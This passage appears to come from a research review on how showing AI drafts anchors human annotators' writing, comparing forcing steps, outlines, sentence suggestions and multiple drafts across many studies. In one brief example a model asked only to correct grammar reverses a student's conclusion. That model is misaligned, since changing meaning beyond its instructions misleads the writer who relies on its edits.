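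The forcing columns pool all three steps, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the steps, so their experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting half a minute.

Forcing also didn't raise accuracy over all the questions. Since it helped with wrong suggestions, it probably lowered accuracy with right ones. The averages imply that, when the suggestion was right, people found the main ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw it at once and about 67% with a forcing step. These estimates rely on rounded figures, and the experiment didn't test the difference directly. If the difference is real, forcing stops improving overall accuracy once fewer than roughly one suggestion in five is wrong. A strong drafting model may well have a lower error rate than that, at least for simple facts.

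Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, but the differences in average ratings were small. On a five-point scale, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate suggestions (2.95 against 2.64). They rated the task as equally difficult, and there was no significant difference in how much they wanted to use the system (3.62 against 3.78) or trusted it (3.72 against 3.91). The claim rests largely on correlations showing that the more people liked or trusted a design, the worse they did when the system was wrong. This may partly be because some people are more trusting and would follow a wrong suggestion under any design.

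The researchers also divided participants by how much they enjoy effortful thinking. In the upper half, forcing reduced agreement with wrong suggestions about the main ingredient from 77% to 57%. In the lower half, agreement fell from 50% to 37%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both halves found the right ingredient more often with forcing, but only the upper half improved significantly on the complete swap. However, the upper half liked and trusted the forcing designs less than immediate suggestions. If a project drops the protocol because annotators complain, those complaints may have come from the people it helps most.

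Two later papers varied the order of the steps. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment in which some trainee teachers responded to a teaching scenario before they saw a model's recommendation. Answering first made them less susceptible to misleading advice. One possible explanation is that they could compare the advice with their own response and notice conflicts. Another is that they felt committed to what they had written, which would make them resist good advice as well as bad. The experiment measured neither mechanism.

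Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked people to judge defendants accused of various crimes. A supposed AI system gave them support either before or after they made their own judgement. Incorrect support affected people's judgements in this much more serious setting too.

If people who answer first catch a draft's errors by comparing it with their own answer, the final answers should combine the best of both. If they just stick to what they wrote, the project pays for drafts that its annotators ignore, and might as well collect references written from scratch. A test to distinguish the two would need good drafts as well as bad ones, to see whether people who answered first still adopt a correction they need.

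### When the system argues with the first answer

Writing an answer first may no longer protect against anchoring if the system responds to that answer. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) had 628 online participants choose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. One of these people wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. In the answer-first condition, a participant who chose resistance training for her would learn that the AI suggested pilates, then read an argument that resistance training may build muscle better but pilates does more for flexibility.

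The simulated system was right on 10 of 14 questions. On the other four, it recommended a worse exercise with an equally fluent argument, even when the participant had chosen the best one. People who answered first followed these wrong suggestions 59% of the time, compared with 58% for people who immediately saw the suggestion with an ordinary explanation of its merits. Overall accuracy was practically the same (57% and 58%), and the small difference in what people learned from the task could be due to chance. Those who answered first also felt less competent and less connected to the AI.

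The researchers suggest that an argument against someone's own choice is more persuasive than a general case for the alternative, and that this cancelled the benefit of deciding first. That's reasonable, but the experiment had no group that answered first and then read an ordinary explanation, so the benefit is "lost" only in comparison with earlier studies on other tasks. And in the meal experiment, the benefit was for the forcing steps as a group, not for answering first in particular.

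An annotation tool could easily recreate this situation by having a model comment on the first answer, for example by listing what it omits. Correct comments would be valuable, but wrong ones would force annotators to defend their answers against well-written objections that the model can keep producing. Until someone compares the two designs on written answers, showing the draft without commentary seems more cautious.

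### Replies to employees' questions

Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, ran the experiment closest to revision-based data collection. They wanted to improve training data for a model that answers employees' questions about benefits, leave and travel. Thirty-four employees of a large company each completed eight tasks, producing 272 replies. In each task they saw a company document, a model's draft reply and a conversation that ended with an employee's question. The drafts came from Flan-T5-XXL, an open model that Google released in 2022, and a fine-tuned version of it. Participants had to submit a reply that answered the question correctly and stayed faithful to the document.

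The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three steps, which appeared in half of that person's tasks:

- **Formulate** was the answer-first protocol. Participants wrote and submitted a reply, then saw it next to the draft and could keep either, edit them or combine them.
- **Highlight** coloured the sentences in the document that were closest in meaning to the draft.
- **Read First** showed the document on its own before the conversation and the draft.

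Four of the drafts were accurate, and the other four contained hallucinations, plausible statements with no basis in the document. Four of the researchers then rated the replies without knowing which step, if any, the participant had used. They scored quality with six yes-or-no questions about faithfulness, accuracy and completeness, and answered a seventh about whether the reply seemed to use the draft.

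Reply quality averaged 5.77 with accurate drafts and 4.34 with hallucinated ones. Replies written with a step were not significantly better than those written without one (p = .079, against the usual threshold of .05), and the three groups did not differ significantly (p = .83). There was also no sign that the steps, together or separately, reduced the gap between accurate and hallucinated drafts.

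That is weak evidence against answering first, because each group had only about 11 people. If the tasks were evenly divided, people who had used Formulate wrote about 23 replies after receiving a hallucinated draft, which is too few to reveal anything but a very large benefit.

The drop in quality from 5.77 to 4.34 is also a poor measure of the harm that bad drafts do. Raters saw signs of the draft in 92% of replies when it was accurate, but in only 13% (about 18 replies) when it was hallucinated. Even if all 18 had scored zero and the others had scored as well as replies written with accurate drafts, the average would have fallen by only about 0.77, roughly half of the actual drop. The rest of the drop must come from replies in which raters saw no trace of the draft.

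The most likely reason is that the questions were harder. Each draft belonged to a fixed task, so no question was paired with both a good draft and a bad one. One of the questions with a hallucinated draft was how many days of maternity leave an employee gets. The correct reply, according to the researchers, was that the agent doesn't know and the employee should speak to their manager. People can get a question like that wrong, just as models can. Participants with hallucinated drafts also lacked the help a good draft would have given.

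The low use of hallucinated drafts may not carry over to current models either. Many of the Flan-T5 drafts were only a sentence or two long, and participants could check them against a document of about 555 words. Current models hallucinate less, but their hallucinations may appear in long, mostly correct answers, where readers can miss them more easily.

### What people did with their first replies

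Answering first can fail when the first answer is a placeholder. One Formulate participant began with "I am sorry but I do not have that information." After reading a hallucinated draft, they told the employee to sign up for benefits with a new employer because the existing benefits might be reduced or eliminated. A placeholder gives its writer nothing to check the draft against and would be useless as a from-scratch reference, so a project needs to set a minimum standard for first answers and reject placeholders.

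The participant had never pressed the button for copying the draft. The button also went unused in 45 of the 142 replies in which raters saw signs of the draft, so a log of copying would have missed nearly a third of them. Comparing the first and final answers is a better way to find borrowed material, but it requires a project that collects an answer before showing the draft.

Some participants who received a hallucinated draft copied it and added a correct answer. In reply to a question about paying for a hotel on a private trip, one participant copied the draft's sentence that the employee could of course use the corporate credit card, then added that employees book such trips with their personal card. A model trained on that reply would learn to contradict itself. The same kind of addition gave a negative weight in the famine example, which is a good reason not to rely on edit distance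 alone.

Ashktorab and colleagues say that people often did this, and treat it as a potential drawback of forcing steps. It can't have been common with hallucinated drafts, since only about 18 replies used such a draft at all, and several of the patterns the researchers describe don't involve a correct addition. Still, a guideline for answer-first work could state that the final answer must be consistent and that annotators shouldn't merge two answers that disagree.

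Several of the paper's other claims are stronger than its tables support. The researchers write that the steps improved overall quality, but a p-value of .079 doesn't establish that. They also say that people in the Formulate group used drafts significantly more than people in the Highlight group on tasks without a step (61% against 42%), but that difference has p = .09. And they classify 19 of the 34 participants as never having used an accurate draft, which is impossible if 92% of replies to accurate drafts used them. Their finding that people who ignored accurate drafts produced almost the best data depends on that classification, so it deserves little weight.

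Their explanation for the Formulate result is still worth testing. Participants found it tiring to write their own replies, and may have relied on the draft whenever the interface didn't require them to write one. One commented that editing someone else's work is always easier than starting from scratch. If the explanation is right, using the protocol for only half of a project's items could make edits on the other half more anchored, and part of any measured benefit would come from making the comparison group worse. Assigning each annotator to only one protocol would avoid this problem.

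### Writers with their own paragraph in hand

Röttger and colleagues used an answer-first order in their much larger experiment on political opinions, although they weren't testing it as a protocol. Their writers finished their own paragraphs before the model's version appeared for editing. They edited the model's version in 23% of cases and preferred it in 63%, so in at least 40% of cases they preferred it unedited, which is a weight of 1.

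Every writer wrote their own paragraph before seeing the draft, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people would have edited even less without doing so. It does show that having a finished answer isn't enough to make people revise a draft or return to their own words. An annotation project that kept only the final texts under these conditions could pay for thousands of human answers and still train mostly on model prose.

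The figures probably overstate the effect in annotation, because each draft started from the writer's own opinion. In the usual answer-first protocol, the draft depends only on the prompt, so an annotator who disagrees with it has more reason to object. But people are likely to care more about their political views than about one of many customer-service replies in a day, so annotators may also be less motivated to object.

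The experiment is also relevant to whether annotators should write key points or a full answer when the model builds its draft from their input. Readers rated every paragraph on 20 scales of 0 to 100, such as how clear it was and how confident its writer seemed. When the model was given only the writer's numerical rating, its version differed from the writer's own by an average of 10.5 points. With bullet points, the difference was only slightly less, at 10.2. With the full paragraph, it was 6.0 points if the prompt told the model to improve the text and 4.8 if the prompt told it to rewrite the text. Giving the model a list of reasons apparently determines what the text argues but does little to preserve how readers perceive the writer.

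A project might conclude that the annotator should write the answer and a model should only polish it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to a finished human text in that case. They used 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the original essays and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to compare each model's revision with the student's own.

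When the researchers plotted the essays by meaning, the students' revisions moved the essays short distances in different directions. The models' revisions moved them further and in a common direction, into a region with no human essays. The models also replaced far more of the vocabulary. On a measure of how much word frequencies change, where 0 means no change, the students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while Claude Haiku, the model whose revisions changed the meaning least, averaged 0.48. Even when the prompt asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and used 40% to 87% more adjectives, whereas the students typically changed the frequency of any word class by less than 5%.

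A larger revision isn't necessarily worse, particularly when an expert has asked for improvements, but some of the changes went well beyond the instructions. One student had concluded that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for them. When Claude Haiku edited the passage for grammar, it reversed the comparison to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. Correcting the grammar did not require this change, although the models had also received the expert's comments on content, which may have led them to do more.

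Nobody checked these revisions for the students. An annotator who had written the essay might have caught the reversal, but Röttger and colleagues' writers give little reason to expect that. If a project wants a model to polish its annotators' answers, it should keep the unpolished versions and show each change separately for the annotator to accept or reject, so that changes in meaning are not missed among punctuation fixes.

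## Does it help to delay the draft or show only part of it?

Delayed reveal hides the draft until a timer runs out or the annotator asks for it. Partial reveal keeps the full draft hidden but shows something smaller, such as an outline. Hiding the draft's prose probably reduces copied wording, since annotators can't copy sentences they can't see. There is little evidence that it makes the content of an answer more independent, and an outline can convey the draft's slant without using any of its words.

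In the first two designs below, the annotator can still see the whole draft. The other four never show it in full, though showing single sentences reveals some of the model's prose.

| Design | What the annotator still writes | Pull it can limit | Pull that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed wait | Only edits, once the draft appears | Any kind, if the annotator forms a view during the wait | Wording, content and structure |
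| Draft on request | The whole answer, unless they ask | Every kind, on items where they don't ask | Every kind, on items where they do |
| Source passages without an answer | The whole answer | The draft's wording and structure | Content, through the choice of passages |
| Outline | Every sentence | Wording | Structure and the choice of points |
| Comments on the annotator's own text | A full answer before any help | Wording and structure | Content that the comments ask for |
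| One sentence at a time | Every sentence they don't accept | Overall structure | Wording of accepted sentences, and the topics they raise |

### One prompt, three designs

In the famine example, the model's draft gave the wrong year and ended with "Nobody could have prevented it", although food continued to leave the country. Suppose the annotator never sees the full draft but gets one of three kinds of help. Both the prompt and the answers are invented.

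| Design | What the annotator sees | Final answer | TER from the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source passages | A passage on the blight of 1845 and another on food exports | The famine began in 1845 after blight ruined the potatoes. The government let food exports continue. | 9/18 = 50% |
| Outline | 1. Blight destroys the potatoes. 2. Why the disaster was unavoidable. | Blight ruined Irish potato crops from 1845. With no other food within reach, mass starvation was inevitable. | 19/20 = 95% |
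| One sentence at a time | After their own first sentence, the suggestion "Nobody could have prevented it." | The famine began in 1845 after blight ruined the potatoes. Nobody could have prevented it. | 3/17 = 18% |

The outline answer is much further from the draft by TER than the answer based on source passages, but it repeats the draft's doubtful claim and adds a reason that the annotator invented to support it. A check for copied text would flag the answer with the accepted sentence and pass the outline answer.

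The source passages lead to a better answer here only because the tool included one about exports. A tool that searched for passages to support its own draft would probably have left that passage out.

### Waiting for the draft, or asking for it

A timed wait is easy to add to an annotation tool, but it leaves no record of what the annotator thought during the wait. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences in accuracy between making people wait 30 seconds for a suggestion, showing it only on request, and having them answer first, so accuracy is not a reason to choose one over the others.

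Forcing steps don't always work, even for decisions. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 373 participants in which three such steps failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgements of psychiatric violence risk.

There is also a reason to expect a wait to help less when people are writing. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) interprets forcing steps as changing how people weigh the effort of thinking against its benefit, because the step makes them put in some of that effort. A half-minute wait is long compared with the time it takes to pick an ingredient from a list, but short compared with the ten minutes a full answer might take. After the wait, editing the draft is still much less work than writing an answer.

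Showing the draft only on request has one advantage over showing it after a delay, because whenever an annotator doesn't ask, the project gets an answer made without the draft. But annotators will probably ask more often on hard items, so those answers are not a random sample and can't provide a fair baseline for measuring anchoring. And if the project pays per item, most annotators may soon ask every time.

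### Evidence without an answer

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) describes the general form of this design. The system withholds its decision at first but provides explanatory information, so people have to consider the options and trade-offs themselves. The paper also criticises existing versions because the information still explains only the machine's decision. In a writing task, the annotator would first see only the passages the model used for its draft. They would write every word themselves, but from evidence the model had already selected.

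Using only the prompt to retrieve passages, before the model writes anything, should reduce this problem, as should giving the annotator the complete source when it's short enough. The Read First step in Ashktorab and colleagues' small experiment gave participants the complete source, but their replies didn't improve significantly. Participants saw the draft afterwards, so we can't infer from this result what people would write from the evidence alone.

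Another approach is to show only part of the model's reasoning. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), de Jong, Paananen and colleagues tested partial explanations, which their subtitle presents as a way to reduce overreliance. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) write that this method makes people reconstruct the missing rationale, and they count it among the approaches that have reduced overreliance.

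Poonsiriwong and colleagues summarise the same experiment less favourably. They say that partial solutions reduced reliance on incorrect answers compared with no explanation, but were less effective than the complete solution. Both accounts can be true because they use different baselines. The claim in the subtitle holds when the alternative is no explanation, but a designer deciding whether to hide part of an existing explanation needs the comparison with the complete one. The summaries also differ on whether the rationale or the solution was partial, though in some tasks a worked solution is itself the explanation.

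A plausible reason for the result is that a partial explanation is harder to check. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task alone. Partial drafts may also be harder to check. Hidden sentences can't end up in the final text, an advantage that doesn't apply to multiple-choice decisions, but the visible parts lose their context. In the famine outline, the heading "Why the disaster was unavoidable" looks like a neutral topic, whereas the full draft would have shown that the model gave no reason for the claim.

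### Questions about a plan

Some writing tools produce a plan before the draft, which outlines the steps the system intends to follow. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether questions about the plan help people find errors. They gave 214 online participants five tasks, including an analysis of product reviews and a reorganisation of council minutes. Participants saw a plan and a draft from GPT-4o, rated how ready both were to use, completed a forcing step, rated them again and wrote feedback. In three tasks, the plan contained a deliberate error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps) that carried over into the draft.

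One group had to pick a step in the plan and identify an assumption behind it. Another chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both tasks, while the control group only clicked a button to proceed.

According to the abstract, the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance". People given that prompt did accept fewer errors than those who answered the what-if question (p = .008 after correction for multiple comparisons). But neither prompt differed significantly from the control, so the result doesn't show that either one reduced overreliance.

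The results are also hard to interpret because a regression the researchers ran as a robustness check contradicts the raw figures. In the regression, the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of accurate feedback (odds ratio 0.45, p = .002), although it had the highest raw accuracy. The regression also reverses the order of the other groups and shows higher accuracy on tasks with errors, while the raw figures show lower accuracy on them. If the researchers accidentally set up the regression to predict inaccurate feedback, that would explain all these reversals, and the assumptions prompt would have beaten the control. But the paper also reports that pairwise comparisons from this regression found no significant difference between the two. The experiment can't support a firm conclusion either way until the researchers clarify the coding.

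Even a clear result would apply only indirectly to revision-based data collection, because participants reviewed text and wrote feedback but never wrote or edited the text. They had also seen the full draft before the forcing step, so the design withheld nothing. In separate interviews with 12 people, five focused on the draft first even though the plan had appeared before it. An annotation tool meant to make people think about the plan would therefore have to hide the draft until they had done so.

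Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) used a design closer to this for novice programmers. Their "Lead and Reveal" technique takes learners through the intermediate steps before showing the model's code. According to Ghosh and colleagues, it was the most effective engagement method in that study. But the aim was to help people learn, and learners have more reason than paid annotators to work through the steps.

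### An outline instead of a full answer

The best evidence on outlines comes from *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026). In this study, 47 online participants read O. Henry's short story "After Twenty Years", in which a wanted man called Bob waits for his old friend Jimmy, who has become a policeman. Each participant completed two tasks, one with a model's help and one without. In the analytical task, participants discussed whether Bob was wise to wait, and those with help received a complete answer. In the creative task, they rewrote the ending from Jimmy's point of view, and those with help received a five-part outline with a suggested focus.

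Welzel and Vincent compared every text with the model's suggestion for that task, including texts by people who had not seen the suggestion. The anchoring gap is the difference in similarity between texts by people who had seen it and texts by people who had not. They measured similarity in four ways. Word overlap is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in either. The other three measures compare grammatical structure, meaning (with an embedding model) and whether the sentences are positive, negative or neutral.

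| Similarity to the suggestion | Full answer: unaided | Full answer: aided | Outline: unaided | Outline: aided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.104 | 0.128* | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| Structure | 0.035 | 0.061* | 0.015 | 0.021 |
| Meaning | 0.670 | 0.707 | 0.615 | 0.643 |
| Sentiment | 0.070 | 0.147* | 0.011 | 0.036* |

An asterisk marks a significant difference from the unaided texts. Seeing a full answer brought people's wording, structure and sentiment closer to it, whereas seeing an outline significantly changed only sentiment. That fits the idea that people can't adopt phrasing they haven't seen.

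The comparison between the two kinds of help is weak because each was used for a different task. People may borrow less when they write fiction than when they analyse it, whatever help they get. An outline also contains few words to borrow, which limits how much word overlap can rise. Each comparison had only about two dozen people on each side. Welzel and Vincent acknowledge that their design doesn't separate the effects of task and format, and they treat their significance tests as exploratory.

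Another problem with showing only an outline is that some annotators will paste the prompt into a chatbot and get a full draft there. The researchers told their 54 recruits not to use other language models, but excluded seven who appeared to have done so. They also cite an estimate that 33% to 46% of crowdworkers use such models for writing tasks. Revising an outside draft is worse for the project than ordinary revision because project staff won't know which draft the annotator saw.

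### Can an outline anchor content more quietly?

The argument against outlines is that the model still chooses the points, but its influence is harder to detect because the annotator's text doesn't share its phrasing. In Baumler and colleagues' study, participants supplied the content and the model wrote the prose, and much of the model's style survived their edits. An outline reverses these roles, and an annotator who fills in five headings may never ask whether a sixth is missing.

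Welzel and Vincent's study gives some support to this objection. The creative outline told people that Jimmy would choose "duty with compassion", which settles the emotional direction of the scene, and their stories moved significantly towards the outline only in sentiment. Similarity in meaning rose by 0.028 with the outline and 0.037 with the full answer, though neither rise was significant. The difference was proportionally larger for word overlap, which rose by 0.006 with the outline and 0.024 with the full answer. So the outline had little apparent effect on wording, but it could have affected meaning nearly as much as a full answer did.

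Of the 47 participants, 22 said they had used the outline and 15 said they had used the full answer, although roughly equal numbers had received each. Among those who used a suggestion, 22 said it gave them direction, while only 10 mentioned wording or paraphrase. But people who used the outline weren't necessarily anchored by it, since they might have chosen the same order of events anyway.

Showing only an outline may also help, because a list of headings is short enough to question point by point. One of Ghosh and colleagues' interviewees noticed from a plan that the model had favoured one stakeholder's perspective, which the task hadn't asked for, but the interface had required the participant to look for assumptions. An outline that annotators can reorder and cut, with a blank line for adding a point of their own, should work better than a fixed one, but neither study tested this.

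The objection is plausible but unproven. Still, the evidence is good enough to show that low TER or word overlap doesn't prove an outline has made answers independent. A larger study could settle much of the question at moderate cost. Given the spread of scores in the creative task, the planning formula for comparing two groups gives about 76 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.028 in meaning.

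### Comments on the annotator's own text

A model can also review the annotator's answer without writing a draft. The annotator has to write a complete answer first, so the project gets both a from-scratch reference and a revised version.

*AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) compared placing a model's comments beside the relevant passages with giving help through an ordinary chat window. The "anchoring" in the title means attaching a comment to a place in the text, not the influence of a draft. A writer can ask the system to find problems such as inconsistent verb tenses. The system stores enough of the surrounding words to identify each passage, to keep the comment in the right place as the text changes.

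With attached comments, writers made more targeted revisions and felt more control and ownership than with a chatbot, but they also reported more cognitive effort. This makes sense because a comment such as "explain why exports continued" identifies a problem but leaves the writer to solve it, whereas a chatbot can easily return a rewritten passage to paste.

Targeted revision should protect the wording that nobody has criticised. But Lou and colleagues compared two forms of model feedback, and people who make every revision themselves can still follow the model's feedback on what matters. If an annotator followed a comment to say more in the famine answer about why relief was impossible, they would add the draft's slant in their own words. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues' exercise study also gives reason for caution, since choosing first didn't protect people from wrong advice against their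 choice. An annotation tool could limit comments to checkable matters, such as factual errors and breaches of the guideline, and leave out advice about what position to take.

### One sentence at a time

Sentence suggestions reintroduce small amounts of the model's prose. In *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), 176 online participants each wrote at least 200 words on three professional writing tasks: an email without help, a proposal with ordinary AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", a persona that acted as a writing coach. Suggestions appeared only when participants clicked a button. Each was a single sentence in grey, of at most 30 tokens (words or parts of words), and participants could accept it up to the next punctuation mark or keep typing.

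These limits were meant to keep the model from taking over the writing. Participants still felt less ownership of the assisted texts than of the email, by about 1.0 point for the proposal and 0.85 for the cover letter on a seven-point scale. Part of the difference could come from the tasks, since people may feel differently about emails and proposals. The study also had no full-draft condition, so it can't show whether sentence suggestions preserve more ownership than ordinary revision.

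Half the participants received suggestions that imitated a sample of their earlier writing. They felt more ownership than the others, by about 0.43 points, but the share of AI text in their writing was about five percentage points higher. Ownership may therefore be a poor measure of whether annotators' answers are independent, because a model that imitates an annotator's style could make its text feel more like their own while they accept more of it.

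A small suggestion doesn't necessarily have a weak influence on content. In Bhat and colleagues' autocomplete study, short suggestions affected which topics people covered. Those suggestions appeared automatically, so requiring a click might give annotators more time to decide what they think. Interactive translation tools also offer suggestions as people write, but the source text determines most of a translation's content.

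### Showing people how close they are

Welzel and Vincent's other proposal is a writing editor with a side panel that compares the writer's text with saved AI output and updates the similarity scores as they type. The panel is meant to make people notice borrowing they would otherwise miss, without withholding any AI output or blocking the borrowing.

Four university students tried the editor while thinking aloud. One noticed a bar jump after pasting text and found this helpful, and another tried to push the bars down. A third concluded from the panel that they could rely on the AI more. The trial illustrates how someone might use such a display, but it had only four participants and no comparison group, so it can't establish whether the display makes their writing more independent.

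Showing the score in an annotation tool could encourage the wrong kind of editing. An annotator who wants a lower score can swap in synonyms and keep every claim, just as the outline answer about the famine scored 95% while keeping the draft's conclusion. Annotators may also rewrite correct sentences if they believe the score affects their pay. It would be safer to collect the scores without showing them and have reviewers read a sample of the items closest to the draft.

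### What the experiments measured

The studies often describe overreliance and control in similar terms, but they measured different things. Only Welzel and Vincent compared final texts with what people wrote unaided for the same prompt.

| Study | Felt control or ownership | Amount of model text | Errors accepted | Independence of final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues, wait or request | | | Fewer, with forcing steps pooled | |
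| de Jong and colleagues, partial explanation | | | Fewer than with no explanation | |
| Ghosh and colleagues, questions about a plan | | | Fewer than with the other prompt, not clearly fewer than the control | |
| Lou and colleagues, attached comments | Higher than with chat | | | |
| Zhang and colleagues, single sentences | Lower than for an unaided email | Higher when suggestions imitated the writer | | |
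| Welzel and Vincent, full answer or outline | | | | Lower with a full answer, unclear with an outline |

Good results on one of these outcomes don't guarantee good results on another. An annotator can catch every factual error in a draft and still keep its structure and argument. Annotators can also write an independent answer that contains more errors than the draft, so a project that hides drafts needs to check accuracy as well as similarity to the draft.

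A direct test for annotation would use the same prompts for everyone and randomly give each person a full draft, an outline, single sentences or no help. The model would write one full draft per prompt and derive the outline and sentences from it. Researchers would score every final answer against the full draft, including answers from people who never saw it, whereas Welzel and Vincent scored their creative texts against the outline. To catch influence that doesn't show up as shared wording, readers who don't know what help each person received could also list each answer's main claims and count those that appear in the draft but rarely in the unaided answers.

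## Do several different drafts weaken the pull of any one of them?

Showing an annotator several drafts can help only where the drafts have different faults. If one draft dates the Irish famine from 1854 and another from 1845, the annotator can see that the date needs checking. But comparing drafts won't expose a fault they all share, such as the claim that nobody could have prevented the famine, and the repetition may make the claim look better established. Experiments with story ideas and writing assistants suggest that varied help can keep different people's texts from becoming alike. There is much less evidence that extra drafts make any one person's text more independent.

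### Averaging drafts that share faults

Suppose readers rate how confident each draft sounds, and a draft's error is the difference between that rating and the level the facts justify. Across many prompts, the errors average zero and have variance s². The errors of two drafts for the same prompt have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. If an editor averages k drafts, the error that remains has variance

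s²(r + (1 − r)/k)

The r inside the brackets is the part of the error that all the drafts share, and averaging can't reduce it. The rest is specific to each draft and shrinks as k grows. With three drafts and r = 0.2, the remaining variance is 0.2 + 0.8/3, or 47% of the original. With r = 0.8 it is 0.8 + 0.2/3, or 87%.

| Correlation of errors | One draft | Two | Three | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
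| 0.2 | 100% | 60% | 47% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 90% | 87% | 80% |

Three drafts reduce the typical size of an error (its standard deviation) by 32% in the first row but only 7% in the second. Two drafts with a correlation of 0.2 also leave less error than any number of drafts with a correlation of 0.8, so a project gains more from finding a different source of drafts than from sampling the same model again.

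The model leaves out bias that the drafts share. If they all tend to sound 8 points too confident, their average will too, whatever the correlation. The model also has no term for what the annotator would have written alone, so it describes the accuracy of the combined drafts rather than anchoring.

The most serious omission is that nobody can average sentences, so annotators may pick one draft and edit it. If they pick whichever appears first, the error variance stays at s² however many drafts they see, and the final wording is as close to a draft as in ordinary revision. An annotator who can reliably recognise the best draft will do better than the average, but one who chooses by fluency may pick a draft that reads well and is wrong.

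A second opinion can also make people too sceptical. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports three randomised experiments on decisions made with an AI system's recommendation. When a second opinion always appeared beside the recommendation, people accepted fewer wrong recommendations but also rejected more right ones. This happened whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI model. In some cases, letting people decide when to ask a peer for a second opinion reduced overreliance without making them reject more right recommendations. In Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues' exercise study, by contrast, a second option did not lower overreliance.

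### One story idea or five

In the closest thing to a direct test, Doshi and Hauser (2024, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*) asked 293 people in the UK to write an eight-sentence adventure story. One group worked alone, another could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. The interface blocked copying and pasting of the ideas. Doshi and Hauser then used embeddings to score, from 0 to 100, how similar each story was to the first idea its writer had received, or to a random idea on the same topic if the writer had received none.

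Unaided stories scored 82.85 on average. Access to one idea raised the score by 4.29 points, and access to up to five raised it by 4.11. On these figures, the extra ideas hardly weakened the pull of the first.

The comparison may obscure a small benefit, because more people requested an idea in the five-idea group (93 of 98) than in the one-idea group (82 of 100). If those who declined wrote like the unaided group, the pull on people who saw an idea was about 5.2 points with one available and 4.3 with up to five. That would be a reduction of about a sixth, but it could easily be due to chance.

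The design also makes a large reduction unlikely. People in the five-idea group requested only 2.55 ideas on average. All the ideas on a topic came from the same prompt, so a writer who switched from the first idea to the third could still write a story that resembled the first idea.

The extra ideas improved the stories. Readers rated stories from the five-idea group 8.1% higher for novelty than unaided ones, compared with 5.4% for the one-idea group. For usefulness, which included suitability for the audience and the chance of publication, the gains were 9.0% and 3.7%. But both groups' stories were more alike than unaided stories, by 0.72 points with up to five ideas and 0.87 with one, and the difference between those figures is well within the margin of error.

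Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, suspected that repeating the same prompt had made the ideas similar. When they ran the prompt 30 times, the ideas had an average similarity of 91.0. They then had a model invent ten personas, such as Carlos, a comedy lover from the Caribbean, and write 30 plots as each. Plots by different personas had an average similarity of 82.9. The personas may not explain the whole drop, because the researchers also switched from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and asked for each persona's plots in a single list, which discourages repetition.

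In the second phase, 97 people wrote stories with no plot, one plot or up to five, drawn at random from the pool. This time the stories did not converge. Their average similarity to the rest of their group was 90.6 without plots, 90.1 with one and 90.2 with up to five. None of these differences is significant, and Wan and Kalman acknowledge that the experiment was underpowered, but the estimates are precise enough to make increases as large as Doshi and Hauser's unlikely. No group received plots from the repeated prompt, so the evidence that varied plots made the difference comes from comparing two separate studies.

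People in the one-plot group saw only one plot each, so any variety that the plots preserved in that group came from giving different people different plots. An annotation project could do the same by drawing each annotator's single draft from a varied pool, without asking anyone to read three. That would protect the variety of the dataset, but each answer might still depend on the draft its annotator saw. Wan and Kalman didn't measure how closely each story followed its plot, and a writer can follow an unusual plot just as closely as a common one.

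It may be hard to generate drafts that differ enough. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now old models, were less diverse than human ideas in all five datasets it drew from earlier studies. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) is less encouraging about prompting for variety. In its experiment on writing metaphors, every pool of texts from simulated writers was less diverse than every human pool, and pushing the models further added diversity only by degrading the text. AI-generated ideas also made people's metaphors more alike, but having AI refine the writers' own ideas preserved their variety.

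### Two assistants with different roles

Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, used more recent models to compare the effects of having two assistants and having one. They recruited 419 people online to write two short essays, one argumentative and one creative, and analysed the 247 who passed an attention check and wrote at least 40 words in each essay. The topics were broad, such as the most important things for students to learn at school.

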